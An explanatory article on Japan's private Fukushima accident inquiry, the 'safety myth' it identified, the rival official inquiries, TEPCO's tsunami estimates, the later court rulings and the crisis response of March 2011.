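# Fukushima's private Independent Investigation Commission and the nuclear "safety myth"

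## The accident and the inquiries that followed

The Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident was a private inquiry into the March 2011 nuclear disaster in Japan. The Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, a new think tank, ran the inquiry and published its findings in February 2012. The commission concluded that Japan had failed to prepare for a severe nuclear accident largely because of a "safety myth," the belief that no such accident could happen at a Japanese plant. The nuclear industry and its allies had promoted this belief to win public acceptance. A parliamentary inquiry that reported about four months later put more emphasis on regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it should oversee. Writers on artificial intelligence now also use the idea of a safety myth to warn about companies that vouch for their own safety.

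### The accident

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest in Japanese history, struck off the country's Pacific coast. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on that coast. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically; Units 4 to 6 were already shut down for inspection. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying, and most of the systems that remove this heat need electricity. The shaking cut the plant off from the grid. Backup diesel generators started, but failed within the hour when the tsunami flooded the site. Engineers call this loss of all alternating current a station blackout. Units 1 and 2 also lost their battery power, which left the operators without gauges or lights.

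The water in the reactors boiled away and the fuel overheated. According to NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the English summary from the parliamentary inquiry, damage to Unit 1's core began at about 18:50 that evening. Unit 3 followed on the morning of 13 March and Unit 2 on the evening of 14 March. All three cores melted. The overheated fuel rods reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded between 12 and 15 March and wrecked the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4.

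The government widened its evacuation zone from 3 to 10 and then to 20 kilometres in 21 hours, according to the timeline in *Participation in the Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Accident*, an account by Endo, a member of the private commission. About 150,000 people left the evacuation zones, according to NAIIC's *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, the parliamentary inquiry's full report in Japanese. Regulators rated the accident at Level 7, the same level as Chernobyl. It was a severe accident in the technical sense, meaning that it went beyond what the plant's designers had provided for and damaged the reactor core.

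Several bodies shared responsibility for preventing the accident. TEPCO ran the plant, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated it. But NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) wrote safety guidelines and double-checked NISA's reviews. Once the accident began, the Kantei, the office of Prime Minister Kan Naoto, took over much of the response.

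### Four inquiries, each distrustful of the others

All of these bodies were at fault in some way, so people also argued over who should investigate them. Lukner and Sakaki (2013), in *Lessons From Fukushima*, compared the four main Japanese inquiries and found that the people behind each one expected the others to be biased.

Kan's Cabinet created the first investigation committee on 24 May 2011, and the prime minister chose its members. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan while the utilities built all of its reactors, feared that Kan's party would use the committee to blame earlier governments. Kusakawa Shozo, a member of another opposition party, pointed out that people in the government would themselves come under investigation. The opposition therefore pressed for an inquiry under the Diet, Japan's parliament. TEPCO meanwhile investigated itself and appointed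 an outside panel to verify the results. The panel's chairman later compared his role to that of a private tutor with no authority over the family that had hired him.

| Inquiry | Who led it | Start | People interviewed | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee | Hatamura Yotaro, a specialist in how things fail | June 2011 | 772 | 23 July 2012 |
| TEPCO | Yamazaki Masao, the company's executive vice-president | June 2011 | about 600 | 20 June 2012 |
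| Private commission | Kitazawa Koichi, a materials scientist | September 2011 | about 300 | 28 February 2012 |
| Diet commission | Kurokawa Kiyoshi, a physician | December 2011 | 1,167 | 5 July 2012 |

The Cabinet Secretariat's *国会事故調及び政府事故調の概要* (2012), an official outline of the inquiries, gives the figures for the Cabinet committee and the Diet commission as cumulative totals, so a person who gave evidence twice is counted twice.

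### How the private commission worked

Funabashi Yoichi, a former editor-in-chief of the Asahi Shimbun newspaper, founded the think tank with a group of like-minded Japanese and became the inquiry's programme director. He expected little from official investigators. In a February 2012 interview quoted by Lukner and Sakaki, he said that in similar situations the government had never informed the public accurately or held a proper investigation, and that the Diet had "done nothing" either. He was more polite in his founding statement, which appears in the International House of Japan's *Message*. He said he was confident that the Cabinet committee would be fair and exacting, but that his own commission would still evaluate its interim findings.

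The foundation took no donations from parties directly connected with the accident. It also decided against working with a university, which was more unusual for a research project of this size. Funabashi's reason was that TEPCO, the other utilities and their lobby, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, had considerable influence over universities through the subsidies they gave.

Some sources give the commission six members and others seven because the number changed when Kurokawa resigned. According to the International House of Japan's *Commission Members*, he was one of seven original members and resigned on 2 December 2011 to chair the Diet's inquiry, so that the private commission would stay independent of it. Lukner and Sakaki add that Kurokawa had led the private commission until then, and that Kitazawa, already a member, replaced him as its leader. *Commission Members* does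 not mention Kurokawa leading the commission.

Kitazawa had been president of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The commission's other members included Endo Tetsuya, a diplomat who had chaired the board of governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency; a former prosecutor-general; a management theorist; a finance economist; and Yamaji Kenji, an energy researcher and the only specialist in nuclear technology.

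Kitazawa described the members as having no direct interest in promoting nuclear power. That seems fair of their work in 2011, but less so of their earlier careers. Endo had been vice-chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the government body that plans nuclear policy, from 1998 to 2003. Yamaji had spent much of his early career at the Central Research Institute of Electric Power Industry. The foundation was stricter about money than about members' past work, and it probably had to be, since few people in Japan could have understood the subject without ever having worked in a related field.

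A working group of about 30 did most of the research and drafting. Endo describes them as young and mid-career academics, think-tank researchers and lawyers. Some journalists also took part. They started in the summer of 2011, before the commission formally existed, and had roughly six months.

The commission interviewed Kan, by then out of office, for about three hours. Endo's list of witnesses also includes Kan's chief cabinet secretary and METI minister at the time of the accident, the chairman of the NSC, the head of NISA, and a sitting member of the rival Cabinet committee. Former TEPCO employees spoke to the commission, but TEPCO's current management refused all cooperation, providing no documents and no interviews with top executives. NISA and the science ministry sent people, but Endo found their explanations unsatisfactory, and the commission could not press them because cooperation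 was voluntary.

The report ran to some 400 pages. It opened with the testimony of a worker who had been at the plant in the first hours, and then came four parts:

1. the course of the accident and the damage;
2. the response by the Kantei, the ministries and local governments;
3. the historical and structural causes;
4. the international setting, including nuclear security and relations with the United States.

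Endo acknowledges that the first two parts of the commission's report "made significant use" of the Cabinet committee's interim report, which had appeared only two months earlier, on 26 December 2011. The third and fourth parts were the commission's own work.

The report sold about 100,000 copies in Japan within months. Funabashi had planned an English version for the summer of 2012, but according to the International House of Japan's *The Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, the English edition came out only in March 2014. The Diet commission, by contrast, published an English summary alongside its Japanese report.

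### What the Diet commission could do, and what that cost

The Diet must have passed the law behind Kurokawa's commission by 7 October 2011, the date the Cabinet Secretariat gives for its promulgation. Japanese documents show that the law took effect on 30 October. Lukner and Sakaki say that the Diet passed it on that later date, and the commission's English summary also says it was "enacted" then. The commission's ten members took office on 8 December. It was the first independent commission the Diet had created.

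The law let NAIIC, the Diet's commission, demand documents, and it used this power for 13 items. If a witness refused to cooperate, it could also ask the Diet to use its constitutional power of investigation. It never did so because, according to its report, every witness it needed came forward. Most of its documents came from more than 2,000 ordinary requests to TEPCO, the regulators and others. The commission made nine visits to nuclear plants. It also surveyed two groups that no other inquiry reached on that scale: 10,633 residents of the evacuated areas and 2,415 people who had been working at the plant on the day of the earthquake.

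The Diet commission also has a reputation for openness, which it deserves by comparison with the Cabinet committee. Hatamura heard his witnesses in private, arguing that public hearings would hinder the search for new facts. Kurokawa's commission opened all 19 of its investigative meetings to the public and streamed all but the first, with English interpretation. But it heard only 38 witnesses in the streamed meetings, which lasted nearly 60 hours, while its hearings and interviews totaled more than 900 hours. Most of the questioning took place in private, although the most senior people mostly answered in public.

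Tanaka, one of the commissioners, recalls in *Report on the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation* that Kurokawa called the job "a virtual mission impossible" because the law allowed only about six months for it. The members split into four working groups with weak links between them. They also had to keep secret for life anything they learned that did not go into the report. The secretariat took this rule seriously enough to cancel the contract of a staff member who had described the commission's methods in a lecture.

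The commission also had little nuclear expertise. Newspapers called Tanaka its only nuclear engineer, a description he rejects. He had designed reactor pressure vessels and worked on Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 4, but had left the industry some 35 years earlier.

Still, one episode in Tanaka's account suggests how official standing could help an investigation. TEPCO had announced that the second and larger tsunami wave arrived at 15:35. A lawyer working for the commission noticed that this was when the wave reached a gauge 1.5 kilometres out to sea. The commission raised this with TEPCO in writing, and the company conceded that the wave had reached the plant about two minutes later. The difference mattered because a TEPCO operator had told the commission that one of Unit 1's backup generators stopped at 15:36 or earlier, before the water could have reached it.

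Partly for this reason, the Diet commission refused to rule out that the earthquake had damaged vital equipment, while the private commission thought such damage unlikely. Tanaka, who helped write this part of the Diet commission's conclusions, was hardly neutral. He had argued in print since the spring of 2011 that the earthquake had broken the reactor's piping. The discrepancy in the timing is real regardless of who found it, but it falls well short of proving that the earthquake stopped the generator.

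### What a private body could still learn

Endo blames the private commission's failure to get TEPCO's cooperation on its lack of authority, but legal power may not have made the difference. TEPCO's managers dealt with both the Cabinet committee and the Diet commission. The Cabinet committee had no particular legal power to compel cooperation, only a Cabinet decision calling on everyone to cooperate, and the Diet commission never had to compel a witness. The private commission's main disadvantage may have been its lack of official standing, rather than its lack of power to punish a refusal. A regulated company risks far less by refusing a think tank than by refusing the Cabinet or parliament.

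The politicians, by contrast, had a reason to talk to the private commission. They had been fighting TEPCO in public over who had mishandled the crisis, and the commission wanted their version. It could question most of the main actors at the Kantei, the prime minister's office, within a year of the events. This made its account of the Kantei strong but risked making the report one-sided, because the commission heard TEPCO's side largely through former employees and other people's reports. The commission does not seem to have favored its witnesses, since it judged most of the Kantei's interventions at the plant to have been useless or harmful. Still, its report is more reliable on what was said in the prime minister's office than on what TEPCO's executives were thinking.

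The commission had little information of its own about events inside the reactors. Its account of them drew on the Cabinet committee's, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. Yamaji had wanted the inquiry to concentrate on how the government and TEPCO responded, which he feared the Cabinet committee would not fully examine. In his *Foreword* to the foundation's later review of the accident, Funabashi calls the 2012 inquiry a crisis investigation rather than an accident investigation.

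TEPCO also could not stop the private commission from studying the history of nuclear policy. The commission could read decades of guidelines, official statements and published research, and interview retired officials, without a subpoena. Lukner and Sakaki judge that it traced the growth of the safety myth in more detail than the other inquiries did. The Cabinet committee conducted far more interviews and had the government's backing, but it noted that the myth existed without explaining its origins.

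A private commission could also meet again whenever it liked. When the foundation set up a second commission in 2019, Nomura Shuya, a law professor who had sat on the Diet commission, told its members that he envied them. He and his former colleagues would have liked to do the same, but they needed legal authority to meet.

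## How the safety myth kept Japan from preparing

The private commission traced Japan's lack of preparation to the need to win public consent for nuclear power. The government had promoted it as a "dream energy" since the 1950s, but the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left strong anti-nuclear feeling in the country. Utilities also needed towns that would accept reactors. Promoters decided that only a promise of absolute safety would win people over, and after that, preparing seriously for an accident looked like admitting that the promise was false.

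The commission defined the safety myth as a belief system with two layers. Suzuki quotes the definition in *Creating the "shape of this country"*, in the foundation's 2021 review. The upper layer was a social taboo about the risk of nuclear disaster. This taboo rested on the lower layer, the interests of the "nuclear village," the Japanese name for the network of utilities, officials, politicians, academics and local leaders who promoted nuclear power.

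In the commission's account, the village feared that if it acknowledged a risk, citizens would demand that plants close until the risk was gone. It also feared that preparations would alarm people living nearby, which could make it harder to find towns willing to host reactors. So it avoided realistic drills. It also avoided backfitting, which means upgrading existing plants to meet new knowledge or rules, because an upgrade implied that the plant had not been absolutely safe before.

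The commission argued that insiders eventually came to find an accident inconceivable. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, it found that they dismissed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as irrelevant to Japan, which they thought had better technology, and treated each accident in Japan as the problem of the company involved. The claim about what insiders believed is the hardest part of the commission's argument to prove, because people can repeat a promise in public without believing it.

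### Drills, blackouts and foreign advice

The commission's most vivid example came from Niigata Prefecture, where an offshore earthquake had shut down the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in 2007. In 2010 the prefecture planned a drill that combined an earthquake with a nuclear accident. NISA, the nuclear regulator, advised that this would cause residents "unnecessary anxiety and misunderstanding," so the prefecture held a joint drill with heavy snow in place of the earthquake. The episode is good evidence of a taboo but weaker evidence that officials believed the safety myth, since an official can worry about alarming residents without thinking that their local plant is safe.

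The rules on power failures had more direct consequences. Under the guidelines of the NSC, Japan's other nuclear safety body, reactor designers did not have to consider a long station blackout, on the grounds that the power lines or backup generators could be expected to be repaired quickly. At Fukushima Daiichi, outside power did not return until 17 March, six days after the earthquake. TEPCO's procedures for abnormal events dated from 1994 and did not cover a prolonged loss of all power. Okuyama, in *TEPCO and its governance*, another chapter of the 2021 review, adds that the plant had no procedures or training for losing its batteries as well.

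Foreign criticism made little difference. In June 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked Japan to clarify how NISA's role differed from the NSC's, especially in writing safety guidelines. The NSC's chairman dismissed the recommendations in 2008, saying that Japan's regulation was outstanding by international standards and had earned high praise. The reply sounds sincere, although the NSC might have written much the same to defend its own position.

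NISA and the NSC used the same guidelines, so a second review was unlikely to catch anything the guidelines had missed. Two ministries that promoted nuclear power also influenced the safety rules. Most NISA officials never became experts because they changed posts every few years, and the utilities had far more money and technical knowledge than the agency. The commission thought that because private companies were carrying out a national nuclear policy, they could excuse themselves by saying they had met the government's standards.

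### What TEPCO knew about tsunamis

The commission also accused TEPCO of ignoring its own research on tsunamis. Much of the detail came out only between 2017 and 2019, when engineers testified and prosecutors' records reached the courts.

Fukushima Daiichi's defences were designed for a tsunami of no more than about 6 metres, and the ground around Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres. TEPCO had calculated the design height with a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in February 2002, on the assumption that no major tsunami-producing earthquake would occur off Fukushima. In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion contradicted that assumption in a long-term forecast, which said that a magnitude 8 earthquake of this kind could strike anywhere along a stretch of the Japan Trench that included the area off Fukushima.

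TEPCO's engineers kept working on the question, and Okuyama gives their main results.

| Date | Estimate |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | A wave above 10 metres at Units 1 to 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years |
| May 2006 | At Unit 5, a wave above 6 metres once in thousands of years, and one of 10 metres once in tens of thousands |
| Spring 2008 | A wave of up to 15.7 metres, if the 2002 forecast was right |
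| By the end of 2010 | A wave above 10 metres at Unit 4 slightly less than once in 10,000 years |

Nuclear engineers commonly ignore events rarer than once in a million years, so all of these waves were too likely to ignore. TEPCO's published estimates were far more reassuring. In 2002 and 2004 it estimated that a containment vessel at Units 1 to 4 would fail between 1.0 and 1.5 times in 100 million years, but the calculation left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

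The Tokyo High Court later warned against simply comparing the chance of a large wave with safety targets for reactor damage, because a wave does not always damage a reactor. That is correct in general but matters less at Fukushima Daiichi, where some of TEPCO's engineers assumed that water a metre above the ground would knock out the power supply, after which damage to the core was almost certain.

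The private commission reported that people inside TEPCO had seen the risk of a larger tsunami by 2006 and dismissed it as "academic." The commission's leaders wrote that this dismissal came in discussions within the nuclear division, while *Lessons From Fukushima* attributes it to high-level company officials.

The question became harder to put off after September 2006, when the government revised its seismic guidelines and NISA told utilities to recheck their plants, including for tsunamis. TEPCO's civil engineers decided to use the 2002 forecast, which led to the 15.7-metre result. On 10 June 2008 they spent more than an hour and a half explaining it to Muto Sakae, deputy head of the nuclear division. The number astonished everyone from the other departments, according to the High Court's judgment, published by the Courts of Japan. The engineers told Muto that the plant might need a 10-metre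 wall on top of the 10-metre-high ground. One of them conceded that the forecast gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but said that it could not be ruled out scientifically and that TEPCO would have to accept it to pass the regulator's review.

On 31 July Muto decided to keep the old design height and ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast. Takao Makoto, one of the engineers, later testified, "I lost heart." The group's manager, Sakai Toshiaki, saw the decision as "buying time." Yamashita Kazuhiko, the second most senior person in their department, told prosecutors that he had considered countermeasures for such a high wave unrealistic, and admitted there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. Yoshida Masao, who headed the department and would be running Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami struck, later told the Cabinet committee that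 academics could say such a wave was possible as much as they liked, but that this was not enough to base a design on.

Muto's decision also delayed later work. In 2009 the civil engineers unsuccessfully proposed a team from several departments. The manager responsible for making equipment earthquake-resistant objected that they could hardly take the problem to busy manufacturers when TEPCO had not settled on a wave height, and Sakai had to agree.

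TEPCO was still trying to influence the official earthquake forecast just before the accident. At a meeting on 3 March 2011, its engineers asked the government officials preparing a new edition to change wording that could suggest earthquakes like the Jogan earthquake of 869 had struck repeatedly. By 8 March the draft contained a new sentence saying there was too little data to tell whether they had. TEPCO maintains that it only wanted the text to be accurate.

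### The dispute over foresight

TEPCO's inquiry concluded in June 2012 that its employees "could not possibly have imagined" such an earthquake and tsunami. The private commission, the Cabinet committee and the Diet commission all rejected this defence. The private commission's leaders cited TEPCO's studies and published research on the tsunami of 869. In their view, that research showed that such a high tsunami should not have been a surprise on this part of the coast.

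The courts have been more lenient with TEPCO's former executives. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former vice-president, Takekuro Ichiro, on charges of professional negligence resulting in death and injury. The court agreed with the lower courts that the accident was unpredictable (The Japan Times, 2025). The case against former chairman Katsumata Tsunehisa had ended when he died.

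Three months later the executives also won a civil case. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court had ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen in a suit shareholders brought on the company's behalf. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on 6 June 2025, ruling that the former executives "cannot be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

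The judgment gives real reasons to doubt the 2002 forecast. Disaster-prevention officials in the Cabinet Office had wanted to hold it back because it included areas with no record of such earthquakes, and no geological surveys supported this. In 2003 the Headquarters itself graded its confidence in both the location and the probability at C, on a scale from A to D. But in a 2004 survey, seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that it could not happen off Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers showed Muto this result in June 2008.

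The High Court asked whether the tsunami was foreseeable enough to create a legal duty that directors would be personally liable for breaching. It also weighed the harm of an accident against TEPCO's duty to supply electricity. A company can reasonably decide to waterproof a door on much weaker evidence than that standard requires, even when experts disagree. Greens Japan (2025), a political party that condemned the ruling, quotes the judges as adding that the former executives should bear "great social responsibility."

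Evacuees who sued the state have lost mainly because they could not show that government action would have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable, by three votes to one according to JAIF, an industry association. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that, even if officials could have foreseen the tsunami, nobody had shown that an order to TEPCO would have prevented the accident. That ruling and seven others became final on 22 January 2026, according to a list from Japan's science ministry (2026). On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court also found the state not liable, but ordered TEPCO to pay some of the 221 plaintiffs a total of about 90 million yen, Xinhua (2026) reported. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for accident damage whether or not it was at fault, so TEPCO can owe compensation even if nobody there could have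 foreseen the tsunami.

TEPCO's 2008 calculation helps explain why judges doubted that an order would have worked. It showed the tsunami peaking at the southern end of the site and reaching only 9.3 metres directly in front of Units 1 to 4, so a seawall designed from it might not have stopped the real wave. Other precautions would have depended less on the wave's direction. In 2017 the Maebashi District Court found that either raising the air intakes or putting backup generators on higher ground would have prevented the accident, although a higher court later cleared the state in that case.

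### Belief or self-interest?

The Diet commission attributed the lack of preparation mainly to regulatory capture. In a passage that Suzuki quotes, it found that regulators and utilities had decided that reactors "will not be stopped." Both had insisted for years that nuclear power was safe, so they wanted to avoid safety shutdowns and lawsuits by anti-nuclear activists. They therefore avoided, weakened or delayed any rule or finding that threatened a running reactor. The utilities' lobby, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, pressed this position on regulators and academics. The commission's examples included the weakening of revisions to the seismic guidelines and improper discussions about regulating severe accidents.

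On this account, the people involved largely knew what they were avoiding. The private commission put more weight on belief, but its definition of the myth also covered self-interest, which makes its explanation hard to disprove. Officials who believed the promise of safety would support it, and so would officials who repeated the promise cynically. The Niigata drill and the blackout guideline fit both accounts.

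The testimony about 2008 is more useful because it shows what particular people thought. TEPCO's civil engineers did not believe in absolute safety. Yamashita's reaction to the 15.7-metre figure looks more like honest disbelief, but he was speaking to prosecutors as a suspect, so he had a reason to present himself well. TEPCO's effort to change the government's wording in March 2011 suggests that the company cared a great deal about how others might use a warning, whatever it thought of the science.

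The best evidence for self-interest came from TEPCO itself. In October 2012 its reform task force acknowledged that the company could have prepared better, and that it had feared new severe-accident measures would alarm local residents, strengthen the anti-nuclear movement and lawsuits, and lead to demands to shut plants until the work was complete. These fears closely match the trap that the private commission had described eight months earlier and the motives that the Diet commission found. TEPCO's managers may still have believed their plants were safe and feared needless alarm, but the task force's account shows that the company weighed the consequences of admitting a risk and did not simply overlook it.

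TEPCO had some reason to disown its past by then. Its first report had provoked a public outcry, and the government was taking control of the company. But Okuyama reports that when TEPCO's reformers prepared a fuller account in March 2013, colleagues fiercely opposed it as "selling out" former executives who might face lawsuits.

Okuyama's account also suggests a more ordinary explanation, poor communication within the company. Reactor specialists dominated the nuclear division, and its civil engineers had trouble getting time with senior managers. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could talk to the managers in the smoking room. The civil engineers understood tsunamis but not what flooding would do to a reactor, and the reactor engineers had the opposite problem. This could have happened without a safety myth and under a strong regulator, although such a regulator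 might have forced the two groups to talk.

### Why Onagawa and Tokai escaped

Two other nuclear plants on the same coast, Onagawa and Tokai Daini, had the same regulators but did not lose all power on 11 March. The private commission's leaders credited precautions that the plants' owners had taken after earlier earthquakes. The Diet commission called the outcome a "lucky coincidence" because it thought neither plant had prepared properly for a tsunami.

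Precaution clearly played some part at Tokai. The plant's owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, based its planning on the 2002 forecast while TEPCO was still debating it. Between December 2008 and September 2009, it spent 33 million yen fitting the plant's buildings with waterproof doors and other flood defences. TEPCO part-owned the company and had sent engineers to work there. In June 2008, TEPCO's civil engineers told Muto that Japan Atomic Power was using the forecast in its planning.

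Tohoku Electric deserves credit for the height of its Onagawa plant, but it was also lucky that the wave was no higher. It had built the plant nearly 15 metres above sea level, and the tsunami reached about 13 metres. But the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, so the water came less than a metre short of flowing over the site. Tohoku Electric had also been no quicker than TEPCO to accept the 2002 forecast. In June 2008, according to the briefing for Muto, it was inclined to think it did not have to treat the forecast as definite.

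Both plants show that weak regulation allowed utilities to neglect tsunami risk but did not force them to. Tokai is also hard to reconcile with the safety-myth explanation, because a company in the same nuclear village improved an existing plant. TEPCO may have exaggerated how much public trust it would lose by making a modest upgrade.

### Kurokawa's argument about culture

Tokai is also evidence against the best-known claim in the Diet commission's English summary. In the foreword, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "made in Japan" and traced its fundamental causes to Japanese culture, including reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have produced the same result.

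This explanation can be criticized for excusing the people and institutions responsible. If anyone in Japan would have made Muto's decision, there is little point in asking why Muto made it. Kurokawa partly answers this in his foreword, where he writes that the report criticized many individuals and organizations harshly, but that its purpose was to learn and not to lay blame. The report itself is much more specific than the foreword, and says that TEPCO, NISA, the NSC and METI all failed to put the most basic safety requirements in place.

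Okuyama answers a similar argument from Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, which in 2017 blamed groupthink and pressure to conform. He agrees that TEPCO had these traits in concentrated form, but calls it a leap in logic to describe them as uniquely Japanese, since many large organizations in Europe, the United States and China share them and many Japanese companies do not. He compares TEPCO's decision in 2008 to one made the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when managers at the American company Morton Thiokol overruled engineers who opposed launching in cold weather. TEPCO's engineers were not especially obedient either, since they told Muto that the plant needed new defences and tried again a year after he put off the decision.

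## How the Prime Minister's office and TEPCO handled the crisis

Under Japan's plan for nuclear emergencies, the affected plant would report to TEPCO's head office in Tokyo, which would inform NISA, which would inform the Kantei. Officials would gather at an off-site centre near the plant to coordinate the response and draft evacuation orders. The first notification went through as intended, but the plan quickly failed after that. According to the Cabinet committee's final report, Yoshida, by then the plant's manager, sent that formal notification of the power loss to NISA through the head office at about 15:42 on 11 March.

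### How the chain of command broke down

The most serious early mistake at the plant involved Unit 1's isolation condenser, an emergency cooling system that relied on battery power. The operators did not realize that its valve had fully or partly closed when the power failed. A worker who saw no steam coming out assumed that the condenser had run dry. To avoid damaging it, he shut it down at about 18:30 for roughly three hours.

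The reactor was probably in serious trouble by then. TEPCO's later computer analysis, which NAIIC reproduces, shows the water dropping below the top of the fuel at about 18:10. The worse problem may have been that Yoshida, his technical chief and the head office all misunderstood the state of the condenser. A working condenser would have slowed the build-up of pressure and reduced the need to vent the reactor's containment vessel (release gas to lower the pressure inside).

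The private commission put the delay in venting Unit 1 at 15 hours. More than seven of those hours passed after TEPCO's leaders had decided to vent, and the commission could not fully explain why. Part of the reason was that workers had to set up the vent line by flashlight as radiation rose, using an accident manual with missing diagrams. The manual was also written for situations in which workers could read the reactor's gauges. Venting succeeded at about 14:30 on 12 March, and the Unit 1 building exploded an hour later.

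Both commissions blamed TEPCO's lack of training more than they blamed the workers. The people who misjudged the condenser had never operated it. NAIIC concluded that with so little training and preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events once the plant lost all power, including its batteries.

No one was clearly in charge at TEPCO's head office. Chairman Katsumata Tsunehisa was in China on business, and President Shimizu Masataka was sightseeing in Nara with his wife. The motorways and the bullet train line to Tokyo were closed, so Shimizu did not reach the office until about 10:00 on 12 March. NAIIC adds that the two men had different ideas of how the company's emergency organization was supposed to work.

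Fukushima's off-site centre was no help because it had lost power, the roads to it were blocked, and it had no air filters to protect its staff from radiation. The government had set up such centres after a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokai in 1999.

NISA should have filled the gap, but its senior officials could not answer Kan's questions and had no proposals for controlling the accident. Almost all the politicians whom the private commission interviewed complained that when the government asked for updates, the agency simply passed the requests on to TEPCO. Kan eventually brought in six outside experts. NISA also seems not to have passed on good information. TEPCO told the agency that it was working to vent Unit 1, but NAIIC found no confirmation that senior people at METI or the Kantei ever heard this, and TEPCO seemed to the Kantei to be stalling.

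The Kantei also made mistakes. It took two hours to declare a nuclear emergency after TEPCO reported that conditions required one, partly because Kan did not know the official response could not start without it. The crisis centre in the Kantei's basement was already busy with the earthquake and tsunami. Kan found it too noisy and worked with a small group upstairs. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, the Cabinet committee thought this left the group with incomplete and one-sided information.

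### Kan's visit and the seawater

On the morning of 12 March, before Unit 1 had been vented, Kan went to the plant. The private commission mentioned the visit only briefly and found that it had no effect on the venting. *Lessons From Fukushima* reports that the Diet commission similarly found that the visit neither hindered nor helped the emergency work.

The Diet commission's English summary is much harsher, saying that the visit took up the operators' time and disrupted the chain of command. These findings are compatible if the main harm came after the visit. The Kantei then communicated directly with the plant and TEPCO's head office, so TEPCO had to report to both NISA and the Kantei. NISA and the other agencies then became more passive about gathering information themselves.

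The second dispute began that evening, when Yoshida's team had no fresh water left and turned to seawater. At the Kantei, Kan asked whether seawater could restart a nuclear chain reaction in Unit 1's damaged fuel. Madarame Haruki, chairman of the NSC, replied that this "could not be denied." The discussion lasted about two hours. According to the Diet commission, Kan did not know that his METI minister had already ordered the injection.

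Seawater had begun flowing into the reactor at 19:04. Takekuro Ichiro, TEPCO's chief liaison with the government, told the head office to hold off until the government decided, and Shimizu passed this on to Yoshida. Yoshida called over the employee in charge of the pumping and whispered, out of range of the video link's microphone, that he should ignore the order he was about to hear. Yoshida then loudly announced that the injection would stop.

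The Diet commission called the government's decision-making chaotic but found that it had no effect on the seawater injection. The injection continued only because Yoshida, the plant manager, disobeyed an order from TEPCO's head office to stop it. The private commission praised his courage and sense of duty but was uneasy that a plant manager had to overrule his head office. TEPCO deserves much of the blame for the order. Its own inquiry said that the company decided to stop the injection because Kan had not approved it and TEPCO regarded him as the highest authority.

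### Did TEPCO mean to abandon the plant?

By the evening of 14 March, workers were struggling to get water into Unit 2 and could not vent it. According to TEPCO, about 700 people were still at the plant, including office staff with no emergency role. Shimizu telephoned leading politicians during the night, and they came to believe that he wanted to pull everyone out.

Kan summoned Shimizu at about 4:30 on 15 March. In TEPCO's account, Shimizu told him the company was not considering a withdrawal. Kan went to TEPCO's headquarters anyway, arriving at 5:35, and told more than 200 people there that withdrawal was out of the question. He said that abandoning the plant would create 10 to 20 sources of radiation, each releasing two to three times as much as Chernobyl. He told them to put their lives on the line and warned that TEPCO would certainly go bankrupt if it left. The government then set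 up a joint headquarters with TEPCO in the building.

The private commission could not establish whether TEPCO had meant to withdraw everyone. It doubted the company's denials because Shimizu's night-time calls were so unusual, and it considered Kan's refusal a turning point because it led to the joint headquarters. The commission's leaders sounded more certain when they wrote in English the next month that TEPCO had indicated it might pull out all its workers.

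The Diet commission found it hard to believe that Kan had stopped a full withdrawal. It found no sign that the plant's managers had considered one or that the head office had decided on one. The evacuation plan drawn up before Shimizu met Kan kept the emergency team at the plant. NISA's head said Shimizu had not consulted him about a full withdrawal, and staff at the off-site centre, who were on TEPCO's video link, said they had heard no discussion of one. The commission called the affair a misunderstanding and mainly blamed Shimizu for failing to explain himself.

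Yoshida's testimony later supported the Diet commission's view of what happened at the plant. The Cabinet committee had interviewed him in 2011, and he had asked in writing that the transcripts stay private. According to *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2014), he feared that people would take his recollections for the whole truth. Newspapers obtained the transcripts after his death, and the government published them on 11 September 2014 along with interviews with 18 other people.

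The Japan Times (2014) reported that Yoshida flatly denied thinking of withdrawing everyone in the roughly 400 pages of transcripts. He knew much less about what people in Tokyo had discussed. A news report reposted as *Mao Yoshida the former chief of Fukushima power plant no.1 died* (2014) quotes him as saying that the head office and the Prime Minister's office "may have been having absurd discussions," but that the workers did not run away.

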